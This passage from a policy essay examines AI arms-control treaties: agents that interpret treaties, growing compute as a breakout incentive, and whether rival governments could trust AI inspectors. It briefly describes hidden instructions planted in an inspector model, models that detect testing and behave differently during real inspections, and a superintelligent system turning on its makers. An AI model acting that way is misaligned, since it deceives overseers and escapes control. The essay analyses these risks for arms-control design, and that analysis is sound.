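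Agents would also have to interpret the treaty. The Soviet Union could fit its SS-19 missile within SALT I's limits because the two sides had never agreed on what "heavy" meant, and American and Russian agents might have disagreed about it as their governments did. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests applying the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation or setting up special tribunals. Either could settle many disputes if both governments told their agents to accept the answer. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements after a few years' work, but that doing the same with more capable systems may be extremely difficult.

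### A prize that grows

Companies go on building data centres while an AI treaty holds, and missile treaties do not face this kind of problem to the same degree. Kokotajlo points out that if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. In the model, if *g* starts at 3 and grows by half each year, it passes the expected loss of 8.1 after three years, even if the inspectors miss nothing. A government that sees this coming may break out earlier, for fear that its rival will.

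Plan A's remedy is to make progress reversible by having both sides destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down. That would keep *g* from growing, but a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to destroy its own. The threat is credible only if each side can destroy the other's data centres, as with the hostages that Schelling's despots exchanged.

A sudden advance could also make it harder to respond to a violation. If a secret project could give one country an overwhelming advantage within months, its rivals might discover it but too late to stop it. Coe and Vaynman's model implies the same problem for any weapon that a state can complete quickly.

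The benefit *b* depends on how the treaty divides power. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept permanent second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get an agreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees the opposite problem in Plan A, which would be hard for Washington to accept because it gives Chinese companies the time and knowledge to catch up. A perfect inspector could show both governments exactly how the gap was changing, but that might make the dispute worse.

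Advocates reasonably reply that uncontrolled AI also threatens the country that builds it. Kokotajlo thinks that under present conditions a superintelligent system would more likely than not turn on its makers, whereas nuclear weapons almost never go off by accident. A leader who believed this would see little to gain from racing and much to gain from the other side's restraint, so the treaty would be much easier to keep than the INF Treaty was. But leaders may not believe it, or may believe it only of their rival's systems. A president who trusts American engineers and fears Chinese ones has reason both to sign a treaty and to cheat on it.

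### Would rivals trust the inspector?

Someone would have to build an AI inspector, and each government would suspect the other of hiding something in the software or the chips. A hidden instruction in a model would be harder to find than the spies Saddam Hussein suspected among UNSCOM's inspectors. Current models also often detect when they are being tested, so an inspector that behaves well in trials might behave differently during real inspections.

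The best reply is that neither side has to trust a shared machine. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out a design in which the parties rely on repeated computation and cross-checks, and need joint confidence only in some simple analogue parts that both can examine. Each government could also run its own AI over the same evidence. If both systems found no violation, a secret instruction in one of them would hardly matter.

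This works well for questions with one right answer, such as whether a computation matches its fingerprint, but less well when the evidence needs judgment. If the American system classified a training run as a violation and the Chinese system classified it as permitted safety research, officials would have to examine the evidence themselves, and a system designed to reveal only a verdict would show them little of it. The United States had the same problem with the 9M729, when it was convinced of a violation but unwilling to publish its proof. Negotiators could agree in advance to let a few named experts from both sides see more of the evidence behind a disputed verdict. That would make the finding easier to believe, but it would also reveal some of the secrets the system was meant to protect.
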